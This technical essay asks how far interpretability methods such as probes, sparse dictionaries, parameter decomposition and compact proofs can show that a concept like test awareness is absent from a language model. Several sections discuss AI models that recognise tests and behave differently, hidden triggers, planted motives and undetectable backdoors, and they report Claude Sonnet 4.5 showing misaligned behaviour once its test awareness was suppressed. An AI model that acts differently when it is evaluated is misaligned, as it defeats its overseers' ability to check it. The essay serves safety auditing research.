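A well-known attempt to understand a network fully is the analysis of a small transformer that learned modular addition. A network can do this task with Fourier methods, by treating numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. Their sum is 420 degrees, the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network can score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The answer 2 then scores 1, while 1 and 3 score 0.87 and the others score less.

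This method doesn't carry digits, because angles wrap around by themselves. A researcher who showed that a network adds this way and does nothing else could therefore rule out carrying without a probe. The difficult part is showing that the network does nothing else.

ARC's strict test for a complete explanation requires that a researcher can use it to deduce the network's accuracy from its weights. The explanation also can't rely on more bits of surprising facts than training could have put into the network. For the 10-parameter network, ARC counts 14 bits for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in four regions and 22 for confirming that they nearly match in the other two. ARC considers the total of 40 bits a plausible amount of selection for training to have done.

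The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest it has studied in depth has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy.

ARC found approximate descriptions for five of the neurons. One holds the largest number seen before the latest input, and another holds the amount by which the latest input raised that maximum. After the inputs 3 and 7, they hold 3 and 4. If the next input is 5, they change to 7 and 0. The other three combine these values with the latest input. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have too many strong connections for ARC to describe them this way, so an auditor couldn't use exhaustion to show that this network never computes, say, the average of its inputs. ARC also hasn't found a way to deduce the network's accuracy that works as well as testing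 it on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

The five neurons were easier to describe because many of their weights were close to zero. OpenAI researchers have tried to get this advantage in larger networks by training transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so that each neuron has fewer connections to explain. However, a concept or computation that is absent from such a transformer may still be present in the ordinary model that a developer wants to release.

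### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation of a network can also help prove a guarantee about its behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier program takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's performance.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 one-layer transformers with about 8,300 parameters each. The transformers read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. There are only 64⁴ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can check them all. Nobody could check every input to a language model, so Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs.

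Gross and colleagues' explanation is that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Each increase of 1 in a number's size multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.44. In the sequence 47, 47, 50, 47, the 50 therefore gets about 41 times as much attention as each 47. That is 93% of the total, and the three 47s share the other 7%. Using the averages they report, a number that received all the attention would score about 21.7 points higher than any other in the output. The 50 therefore leads the 47 by (0.93 − 0.07) × 21.7 ≈ 18.7 points.

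The explanation ignores some small effects, such as the order of the numbers. Suppose a calculation on the weights shows that these effects can never change the lead by more than 8 points. The network must then get every sequence with a larger lead right. In the sequence 49, 49, 50, 49, the 50 leads by only (0.534 − 0.466) × 21.7 ≈ 1.5 points. The network may still get this sequence right, but the proof has to count it as a possible error. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of sequences with a lead of more than 8 points.

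A short proof also has to cover many sequences at once. One of the proofs uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. It considers simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers as the original and at most one other number. If the network is right on all the simpler versions of a sequence, it must be right on the original too. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, instead of its fourth power. Other proofs use more of the explanation to avoid even that many cases:

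| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check the simpler sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without a step that keeps related effects together | 34.9% | 2 million |

The guarantee weakens because the shorter proofs take the worst case for different parts of the network separately. Suppose two parts depend on the last number. For some last numbers, the first part adds 3 points to the correct answer's lead and the second subtracts 2. For others, the first subtracts 2 and the second adds 3. Together they always add 1 point, but a proof that takes the worst value of each part separately gets −2 − 2 = −4, a total that can never occur. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by separating out the portion of one part that depends on the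 last number and adding it to the other part before taking the worst case. The last row of the table shows the result without that step.

Small errors also build up from one calculation to the next. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof gave no useful guarantee. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small in practice. They also couldn't find a way to verify the copying step with much less computation, although they knew what it did.

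Unlike ordinary explanations, these proofs hold whatever the network's weights are, so a mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. The auditor therefore doesn't have to trust anyone's description of the parts.

A guarantee that covers 95.3% of sequences leaves about 790,000 on which the network might do anything, and even one of those could be a hidden trigger. Proving that something never happens requires a guarantee that covers every input and an exact definition of what must not happen. That definition is easy to write for "outputs the wrong number" but very hard to write for "works out that the conversation is a test".

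### Dividing up the weights

Researchers have also begun to decompose small language models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that activation-based methods can show what was active on an input and what it did, but don't provide a standard way to divide the model itself into a few reusable mechanisms. Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead. If the parts add up to the original weights, together they give the same output as the network on every possible input, so the first premise holds.

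The simplest kind of part measures how far an activation extends along one direction and writes a proportional amount along another. For a weight matrix W, the decomposition is

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Here part c reads along v_c and writes along u_c, and Δ is a remainder that makes the sum exact. An earlier method stored each part as a full set of network weights, which took too much memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the approach more practical, partly by using these simpler parts. In a matrix with 768 rows and columns, one such part takes 1,536 numbers instead of about 590,000.

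Many sets of parts add up to W, so training selects for simple parts, only a few of which matter on any one input. A second network learns to predict which parts matter. The output should stay the same when researchers remove any combination of the others. This test is stricter than removing all the others at once, because two parts may push the output in opposite directions. Removing both may then change nothing even though removing either one alone does, so both should count as important.

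In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the embedding matrices, which convert tokens into vectors and back and contain more than half of the parameters. They found about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. Most of the parts they examined were active on a recognisable category of text. They also traced how parts work together in selected tasks, such as choosing a gendered pronoun or closing a bracket.

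The remainder Δ makes the weights add up exactly, but it has no description. Removing the supposedly unimportant parts raised the loss on predicting text from 2.71 to between 2.84 and 3.02, depending on the kind of removal. Bushnaq and colleagues also used an algorithm to search for the most damaging combination of removals. After 20 steps, the predictions differed from the original model's by 0.83, on a measure where 0 means they are identical. After 320 steps, the difference was 40.

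The auditor's 32-layer model would have about 6 billion parameters outside its embeddings, over 200 times as many as this one. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the work by decomposing only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs. The auditor could use this to study how her model handles known tests, but the result wouldn't cover a mechanism that is active only on inputs she left out.

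### Several decompositions of one network

Even an exact decomposition may not show whether a computation is absent. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers, a and b, without changing them. One exact decomposition has one part that carries a and another that carries b. A second has one part for their sum and one for their difference. If a is 3 and b is 1, the sum part writes (2, 2) and the difference part writes (1, −1), which add up to the original (3, 1).

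Both decompositions have two simple parts and are exact on every input. An auditor who wants to show that the layer doesn't compute a + b would succeed with the first decomposition and fail with the second. The 2025 result mentioned earlier, that many circuits can fit one algorithm and many algorithms can fit one circuit, is a more general version of this problem.

Preferring the list with fewer active parts can break the tie, but which list that is depends on the data. The first list needs only one part on most inputs if one of the two numbers is usually zero, and the second does if the two numbers are usually equal. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that there are probably several measures of simplicity and that theirs may not be the best. They also note that one first has to accept that networks beyond toy examples have true mechanisms at all.

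The auditor can avoid the problem by making a claim that doesn't depend on how she divides the network. For example, ARC's 10-parameter network never picks the wrong number when the two numbers in a pair are clearly different, however one divides it. The guarantees that Gross and colleagues proved also hold under any other explanation. If she has to claim that an internal computation is absent, she should at least check that it is missing from every equally well-fitting decomposition she can find.

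### Harmless parts in combination

Checking parts one at a time can miss a computation that several of them perform together. In the second layer of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, one part is active on some linking verbs, such as forms of "to be". This part and another, which interact through attention, together detect the word "it" followed by such a verb. An auditor could easily miss this detector if she searched only the descriptions of single parts. To check combinations too, she would have to consider 50 million pairs and more than 160 billion groups of three, given about 10,000 parts.

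In the audit, one part might recognise multiple-choice questions, another might recognise text without typing errors, and a third might make replies more cautious. None represents "this conversation is a test", but if the first two activate the third, the model will be more cautious in many tests. *Critiques of Interpretability*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, similarly objects to enumerative safety because risk often comes from high-level behaviour rather than individual features.

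A model may also behave as if it knows something that it doesn't explicitly represent. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the example of the chess program AlphaZero, which may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations favoured it. The program as a whole behaves as if it knows that the move is better, but it may have no internal variable that represents why. Similarly, many animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their number of descendants without representing that goal anywhere.

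These examples are a serious problem for a list of features. They don't refute the argument by exhaustion, because its fourth premise covers combinations, but they make that premise much harder to establish. To check that no combination of parts amounts to detecting tests, an auditor might have to understand nearly everything the model does with conversations. She would also have to decide whether a model has the concept if it merely acts differently in tests, through many separate habits. The developer might be right that no part represents the concept and still mislead readers about how the model behaves.

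### Lists that mirror the data

A long list of features can reflect the data more than the network. The essay on the strong feature hypothesis describes a hypothetical model that represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features. A dictionary with enough entries might instead learn a separate entry for each of the nine combinations, such as "red circle". An auditor would then find no entry for "red", although the model represents it, and nine entries for combinations that the model does not represent as units. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports this kind of result in networks with only two hidden dimensions.

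In the extreme case, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every activation in its training data. It would reconstruct those activations perfectly but reveal almost nothing about how the network processes new inputs. Adding entries therefore doesn't necessarily bring a researcher closer to a complete description.

Parameter decomposition should be less prone to this error. Suppose three parts, for red circles, red squares and red triangles, each contained the whole mechanism for "red". On a red circle, the other two parts would count as unimportant, yet leaving them in place would triple the effect of "red". This would break the rule that removing any combination of unimportant parts must leave the output unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues found less feature splitting than in two kinds of sparse dictionary, but their method still relies on data to decide which parts matter.

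Some parts may be hard to describe by any method. The essay gives the example of a variable that counts repetitions in a program's loop. The variable corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so a description based on example texts would probably miss its purpose, which is clear only once one understands the surrounding program. The essay concludes that finding features is a good way to show that a model represents something worrying, but a poor basis for guaranteeing that it doesn't.

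### Looking for larger structure

Olah responds to the problem of endless lists by suggesting that features may come in organised families. Some language models have neurons for a particular token in a particular language. If a model had such features for 1,000 words in each of 50 languages, a researcher could describe all 50,000 with one rule, much as she can understand a large database without reading every entry. Olah also points to image models in which related features connect more strongly to each other, so the weights might reveal the families. He expects language models to have similar structure but thinks superposition hides it.

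Other researchers would use a dictionary only as a starting point. They would look for the general mechanism that produces a whole group of entries, rather than treat each entry as a basic unit. If a model has learned a general way to recognise tests, that mechanism should work on many kinds of test, so finding it might be easier than listing every sign of a test.

Olah also considers having AI systems describe the features, which could help with models too large for people to study by hand. But he worries about relying on AI to audit the safety of AI, because the auditing system might not be trustworthy. The premise that every description is correct would then depend on that system being trustworthy.

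Finding larger structure would make the first half of an audit easier, because the auditor would have fewer things to describe. But to rule something out, she would still have to show that each rule has no exceptions. A rule might correctly describe 49,999 of 50,000 word features while the remaining one also responds to a hidden trigger, and a summary of the features would give her no reason to look at that one.

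## How residual error limits both programmes

Every search method described so far has some residual error. A decomposition fails to reproduce part of the activations or the behaviour, and a probe gets some cases wrong. This error undermines the argument by exhaustion, because a concept missing from the list of parts may be in what the decomposition fails to reproduce. Researchers usually report the error as an average, which can be small even when the method misses an entire concept.

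### A rare concept hardly changes the average

Suppose a concept is active on 1 token in 1,000, and that it makes up a quarter of the activation's squared length when it is active. Its share of the total variance is then

0.001 × 0.25 = 0.00025, or 0.025%

A dictionary can explain 99% of the variance and still completely miss a concept that accounts for 0.025% of it. The unexplained 1% is 40 times the concept's share, and missing the concept lowers the dictionary's score by only 0.025 percentage points.

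The calculation measures squared length from the average activation. It assumes that the concept's contribution is at right angles to everything else, so that the squared lengths add up, and is zero on other tokens. It also assumes that activations containing the concept are not longer than usual. If they were twice as long, the concept's share would rise to about 0.1%, still a tenth of what the dictionary leaves out.

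A quarter is generous, since in the earlier experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the part of an item's vector that most affected the answer made up only 6% to 7% of its variance. Signs of a test may also be much rarer. A concept active on 1 token in 50,000, as in the earlier dictionary example, accounts for 0.0005% of the variance even if it makes up a quarter of the squared length on that token. A dictionary that explains 99% of the variance leaves 1% unexplained, which is 2,000 times the concept's share.

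Average error is the wrong measure here because it weights every token equally, while the auditor's claim depends on the few tokens where the concept would be active. On those tokens, missing the concept leaves at least 25% of the squared length unexplained.

Two dictionaries can also have the same average error but lose different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves this for linear probes refitted to the reconstructed activations. For example, suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and one dictionary blurs the first number while another blurs the second by the same amount. Their average errors are equal, but a probe that needs the first number works better on the second dictionary's reconstructions.

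Deshpande also trained dictionaries for GPT-2 Small with an extra loss term that penalised changes in linear probes' predictions. This reduced the distortion of those predictions by about 11% without increasing the reconstruction error, although some predictions got worse. On synthetic data, specifying in advance which properties to protect reduced their distortion by 25%. An auditor could try to protect "this conversation is a test" in the same way, but she would have to choose that concept beforehand, and fitting a probe to the raw activations would then be simpler.

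Unexplained variance can also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six dictionaries at one place in Gemma-3 1B. Across three tasks, unexplained variance correlated only weakly (−0.11 to −0.01) with errors in predicting the direction of the features' combined effects. In experiments on Pythia-1.4B, *ReSAE* (2026) found that dictionaries with lower explained variance harmed the model's text predictions less when their reconstructions replaced activations in several layers at once.

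### What the remainder contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector itself, which is the activation minus the dictionary's reconstruction. Using public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they tried to predict the error from the activation with a linear map. This works if the dictionary ignores some directions entirely. For example, if an activation is (3, 1) and the dictionary reconstructs only the first number, the error is (0, 1), which a linear map can produce by keeping only the second number.

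The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. A linear probe predicted the size of the error better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. Larger and smaller dictionaries also tended to have large errors on the same tokens, so a larger dictionary may give the auditor little independent evidence about those tokens.

In the middle layers, the part of the error that the map couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active entries was fixed. Engels and colleagues suspect that this part contains few ordinary features that a larger dictionary would learn. If they are right, adding entries can't reduce the error below a certain level. When they used a more powerful method to choose among existing entries, the total error fell slightly, but the unpredictable part stayed almost the same.

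An auditor can search the remainder by training another dictionary on it. Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on the two parts of one dictionary's error. These left 54% of the variance unexplained in the predictable part and 59% in the other part, where their entries were also harder to interpret. If a first dictionary leaves 25% of the original variance unexplained and each further one leaves 56% of what remains, it would take about a dozen more to reduce the remainder to 0.025%, the rare concept's share of the variance. Later dictionaries would probably do worse than the first few.

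The remainder also affects what the model does. In early 2024, experiments on GPT-2 Small showed that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. This suggested that dictionaries systematically left out things the model used.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that much of this gap came from the choice of comparison. Real activations vary more along some directions than others, and a random direction tends to have less influence on the output. They instead moved each activation along the difference between two other activations, using both real and simulated ones. The average change in the predictions was then generally close to that caused by the dictionary's error, although the match varied between layers. The errors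 no longer look unusually harmful, but an auditor can't dismiss them as noise, because they have about as much effect as ordinary differences between activations.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how such errors accumulate over a whole computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary that imitates a transformer's MLP blocks, which transform the vector at each position separately. Each feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later layers.

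Substituting the transcoder for the blocks produces a replacement model. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features, and its replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add whatever the transcoder missed back in as error nodes, so that the output matches the original exactly. An error node influences later nodes but has no inputs and no description. They use two scores to measure how much the graph leaves unexplained:

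- The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that does not come from error nodes, with more important nodes counting more.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that a researcher can trace back to the prompt instead of to an error node.

One example graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The replacement score is lower because errors build up along a path. If a fifth of the input at every step came from error nodes, a researcher could trace 64% of the influence back through two steps but only 41% through four.

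On some prompts, the errors hide almost all of the computation. In one case, a model refused a request for malware that the user had disguised with scrambled capital letters and spelling. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. They note that the prompt was very unlike typical text. The inputs that trigger a hidden behaviour may be just as unusual, in which case the error may be largest on the inputs an auditor most needs to explain.

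The graphs also treat the model's attention patterns as fixed, and the scores don't measure what this omits. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed a feature for the correct option leading to the answer "B". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers report "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found features for planned rhyme words in about half of the poems they investigated. For the other half, they can't tell whether the model didn't plan or the transcoder lacked features for the planned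 words, so those null results are only weak evidence that planning was absent.

Results from 2026 are better for small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The transcoders still left 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs on the larger Qwen3-8B-Base. The best left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, averaged over 36 layers. In layers 15 to 19, a design that gave every layer the same number of active features left more than 40% unexplained, and the paper's new design reduced this by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. These figures exclude tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of which are the first token of a text.

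Another design in the comparison needed an activation threshold for each feature, which Zhuo and colleagues estimated from the training batches where the feature had been active. Features tend to be active in bursts, so these batches were unrepresentative and the thresholds came out too high, especially for rare features. Unexplained variance rose from 27% during training to 29% on new data.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that using all of a model's own neurons gives a perfect replacement score of 1.0. That leaves no error, but single neurons are so hard to interpret that an auditor still couldn't tell which concepts were missing.

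### Whether 99.99% would be enough

In 2025, interpretability researchers debated how much of a model they would have to understand to rule out deception. One of them asked whether 90%, 99% or 99.99% would be enough. The answer depends partly on what the percentage measures. If it is the share of variance explained, the earlier calculation shows how common a concept can be and still be missing entirely. The table assumes again that the concept makes up a quarter of the squared length when active:

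| Variance explained | A concept could be missing entirely if active on at most |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 2 tokens in 5 |
| 99% | 1 token in 25 |
| 99.9% | 1 token in 250 |
| 99.99% | 1 token in 2,500 |

At 99.99%, a dictionary could completely miss a concept active on 1 token in 50,000, but not one active on 1 token in 1,000. At any percentage below 100, it could miss a sufficiently rare concept.

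The percentage of loss recovered can also make a replacement look better than it is. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, wiping out a layer raises the loss to 12, and inserting the dictionary's reconstruction gives 2.5. The reconstruction has recovered 95% of the difference, but if the loss uses natural logarithms, the remaining increase of 0.5 means the typical probability of the correct next token has fallen by 39%.

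Another participant in the debate proposed running only the part of the network that researchers understand and discarding the rest. If a deceptive mechanism is somewhere in the 0.1% that nobody could explain, this removes it without anyone having to find it. The proposal is attractive because nobody has to prove that the discarded part is harmless. The developer would claim that the mechanism is absent from the new model rather than from the original.

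The new model would still have to work. The replacement for the 18-layer model predicted a different next token from the original on half of the test prompts, and small differences accumulate over a long reply. Even if the two models had a 99% chance of matching at each token, independently of the others, only 0.7% of 500-token replies would match throughout.

Many mismatches would be harmless, so usefulness is a fairer test than exact agreement. The existing evidence is discouraging. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes circuits of about 100 dictionary entries that explained most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on a grammar task, but removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model. This doesn't test the proposal under the conditions it assumes, because current dictionaries for language models are far from explaining 99.9%.

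The researcher who had posed the question replied that even the understood part could carry unwanted content, either in the exact values of the activations or in features that don't mean quite what people think. The earlier magnitude code, h = a + 0.4b with a and b each +1 or −1, illustrates the first possibility. A dictionary entry that is active whenever h is positive could correctly be labelled "a is +1". But its strength also reveals b, because it is 1.4 when b is +1 and 0.6 when b is −1, even with no reconstruction error. If b recorded whether the conversation was a test, discarding the remainder would not remove that information.

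A researcher could try to prevent this by rounding the strengths before passing them on. In the example, recording only whether the entry is active would erase b. But rounding also adds error, so she would have to check again that the model still worked.

Wrong descriptions are harder to guard against. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features even for addition, where they could check a feature against every sum in the range they studied. They concluded from example texts that one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Low reconstruction error doesn't prevent such mistakes. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, when dictionaries are trained with limited computing power, their reconstruction quality can seem to have stopped improving while dictionaries from different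 seeds are still hardly more alike than random ones.

A decomposition can also reproduce a model's activations by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder with no error on its training data could still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. They tested for this by making the same changes to the original model and to the version with error nodes. One layer later, the effects on the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers.

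These objections don't refute the idea of running only the understood part. The researcher who raised them accepted that a stricter definition of understanding might answer them, but still worried about what could emerge from combining many parts that each make sense. If the rest of the network is discarded, we no longer have to explain everything the original network does, but the claim of absence depends even more on having correctly described the parts we keep and their combinations.

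### What a probe misses

In concept reading, the residual error is the set of cases a probe gets wrong. Average accuracy can hide these cases, just as average variance hides a missing feature. A concept active on 1 in 1,000 tokens occurs 1,000 times in a million tokens. A probe that finds 600 of these occurrences and raises no false alarms classifies 99.96% of tokens correctly, although its sensitivity is only 60%. A probe that never reports the concept classifies 99.9% correctly.

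Decomposition has an advantage when the auditor has no labels. She can subtract a dictionary's reconstruction from the activation on any input, and a large error shows that the dictionary has failed there. On the disguised malware request, the error nodes made the gap in the explanation obvious. With a probe, she can't tell from a low score whether the concept is absent or the probe has failed to detect it. Levinstein and Herrmann discovered that their truth probes failed on negated statements only because they knew which statements were true.

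A linear probe also has a computable remainder, which is the part of the activation orthogonal to its weights. But this is most of the activation even for an excellent probe, so its size provides almost no evidence about missed concepts.

An auditor can also use the error on individual tokens to decide where to look. Suppose a dictionary usually leaves 25% of the squared length unexplained, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between tokens, and misses the rare concept entirely. On tokens with the concept, it leaves about 44% unexplained on average, which is the quarter of the squared length due to the concept plus a quarter of the rest. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 1% of ordinary tokens also exceed 44%. About 1 in 20 of all tokens above 44% would then contain the concept, compared with 1 in 1,000 overall.

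She would still have to recognise what those tokens had in common. If the concept made up only 5% of the squared length, the same method would make it less than twice as common among the tokens she read. Finding no suspicious pattern would then be weak evidence that the concept was absent.

If she has labelled examples, she can combine the two approaches by fitting separate probes to the activations, the reconstructions and the error vectors. If the probe on the activations succeeds but the one on the reconstructions fails, the dictionary has probably lost the concept, and the probe on the errors may find it. If all three fail, she again needs a positive control.

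Better versions of either approach would still have a limit. Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant certain behaviours that no efficient method can detect.

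## Comparing the costs and writing the claim down

No search can rule out everything, so an auditor has to decide which searches are worth paying for and how to word the result.

### What each method costs

Fitting a linear probe takes very little computation. A thousand passes over 300 saved activations take about 5 billion arithmetic operations, while the auditor's 32-layer model needs roughly 12 billion to process a single token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that its probes used about a millionth as much computation as language models doing the same monitoring. That figure excludes the computation that produces the activations, because the monitored model does it anyway.

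Most of the work goes into preparing the data. For that study, researchers had GPT-4o invent situations and write user messages about them. They discarded ambiguous cases, removed messages whose labels could be guessed from a few words, and checked samples of the labels by hand. With a cutoff that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. The test data also left out ambiguous cases, so the probe is probably less sensitive to subtle ones.

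An activation oracle takes more compute to train, but one oracle can answer questions about many concepts. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million training examples, which took 10 GPU-hours on an Nvidia H100 for Qwen3-8B and 90 on an H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. They then tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. On models that hint at a secret word, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly follow encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. These results may soon be out of date, because *Building Better Activation Oracles* expects substantial gains from a better training task.

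Natural language autoencoders take even more compute. Each description can be up to 500 tokens long, so reading one layer of a 2,000-token conversation could mean generating a million tokens. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), running one over every token of a long transcript is impractical. Anthropic also had an AI agent audit a model with a planted motive. The agent found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one. The autoencoder is therefore useful for discovery, but failing to find a motive this way is hardly evidence that there is none.

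For dictionaries, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* fits a curve to results from GPT-4:

unexplained share = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

Here C is the compute used for the dictionary, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. Increasing C a hundredfold, from a ten-millionth to a hundred-thousandth, reduces the unexplained share from 31% to 24%. The curve never falls below 9%, although nobody knows whether it holds at much larger values of C.

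A dictionary can also lack the concept an auditor needs. In the audit of the planted motive, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a dictionary trained on general data had entries for symptoms of the motive, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive itself.

The effort required for circuit analysis is the hardest to estimate. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says only that elaborate methods for studying a model's internals were expensive to apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's researchers were satisfied with about a quarter of their attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so an auditor should expect to make about four attempts per success.

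| Method | Main cost | Strongest claim of absence it usually supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples and controls for each concept | No linear signal above a stated strength in the places and kinds of input searched |
| Trained reader | Tens of processor-hours for an oracle, plus control models for each concept | The reader did not report the concept under conditions where it usually reports it |
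| Sparse dictionary | Training for each layer, then labelling and searching | No entry or small group of entries in this dictionary tracks the concept |
| Circuit analysis | Expert labour on each prompt, with frequent failures | The traced part of the mechanism does not use the concept on these prompts |

The more demanding approach can currently support a claim about every input only for tiny networks. For a large language model, the claim in the last row covers fewer inputs than the claim in the first, because it applies only to the prompts that somebody has analysed.

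### The cost of validation

Gerard Boxo argues in *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* that tools that take little effort to use move the work of understanding a model from using the tool to validating it. Boxo's example is a probe for deception. Fitting one takes only a few examples, but testing it takes cases where a model is definitely deceiving someone. A reply that looks deceptive doesn't prove that the model reasoned deceptively.

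Deliberately producing such cases creates other problems. If a researcher prompts the model to deceive, the probe may detect traces of the prompt. If she trains a model to deceive, she needs evidence that it does so for the intended reasons. She also needs scores from harmless models to know what counts as a high score, but models trained in different ways may write in different styles or at different lengths. Boxo considers probes reasonable for tasks that people can judge from the text alone, such as detecting attempts to get around a model's safeguards. For hidden deception, Boxo thinks researchers need better mechanistic interpretability or better behavioural tests.

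Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, support much of this. They point out that a sleeper agent may only be acting on reflex, like an opossum playing dead, and that a detector that works on reflexes may not work on a model that plans around what its user believes. Roleplay also causes trouble. When they told Gemini to stop roleplaying, it almost always dropped the character that an honesty benchmark had assigned it, so its false statements may have been acting. They examine five workarounds, including using written reasoning as a source of labels, and judge them valuable but insufficient.

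An auditor can avoid part of this work by choosing her claim carefully. She collected the conversations and knows which are tests, so she already has the labels she needs to check whether a probe can distinguish tests from ordinary conversations. But if she claims that the model never believes it is being tested, she needs labels for the model's beliefs, which is the same problem that researchers who study deception have.

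Google DeepMind had already published the position that Boxo criticises. Its interpretability team announced in late 2025 that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. The team now starts with the simplest method that might work and judges it on a proxy task, a measurable task on current models that stands in for the real goal. Its stated reasons are that dictionaries have substantial errors that show no sign of going away, that models compensate for interventions, and that methods that use a model's internals are not inherently more rigorous than methods that don't.

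Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers suppressed this awareness by making a vector from a single pair of prompts and subtracting it from the activations. The model then showed misaligned behaviour at a rate of about 8%. The original 0% was a null result, and a method that takes little effort showed that it was unreliable.

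The best reply to Boxo is that tools requiring more resources need validation too. A commenter on Boxo's post makes a similar point, that mechanistic interpretability also has to produce behavioural evidence in an audit. Earlier sections described dictionary entries with misleading labels and transcoders that work differently from the model they imitate. Detecting such errors takes experiments, so an auditor who uses a decomposition needs resources both to obtain it and to validate it.

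But Boxo's argument is stronger for claims of absence than for the successes that Google DeepMind describes. Subtracting the vector from Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its behaviour, which was evidence that the vector mattered, whereas a failed search produces no such change. Google DeepMind also reports that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to blackmail anyone. A researcher who counted only the mentions could have concluded that the model's awareness of being tested was gone. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh similarly worries that researchers will treat an improved metric as knowledge about the model.

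The pragmatic approach doesn't promise proof of absence. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes reverse engineering a model to be sure it contains no deception as a narrow way for interpretability to help. According to Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview, Nanda hopes to detect 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, alongside other safety techniques. If that meant an 81% chance of detecting a given concept, a null result would lower a 30% belief that the concept is present to about 8%. That reduction is useful for monitoring, but 8% is too high for a developer who wants to claim the concept is absent.

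### Finishing the audit

Suppose the auditor now follows the search plan for layers, positions and inputs, with more training conversations than before, and finds nothing. In her positive control, the search found 95% of planted cases. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the model would store the concept in a form her probes can read, and an 80% chance that she looked where it appears. "Present" here includes forms that a linear probe can't read. If the three chances are independent, her overall sensitivity is

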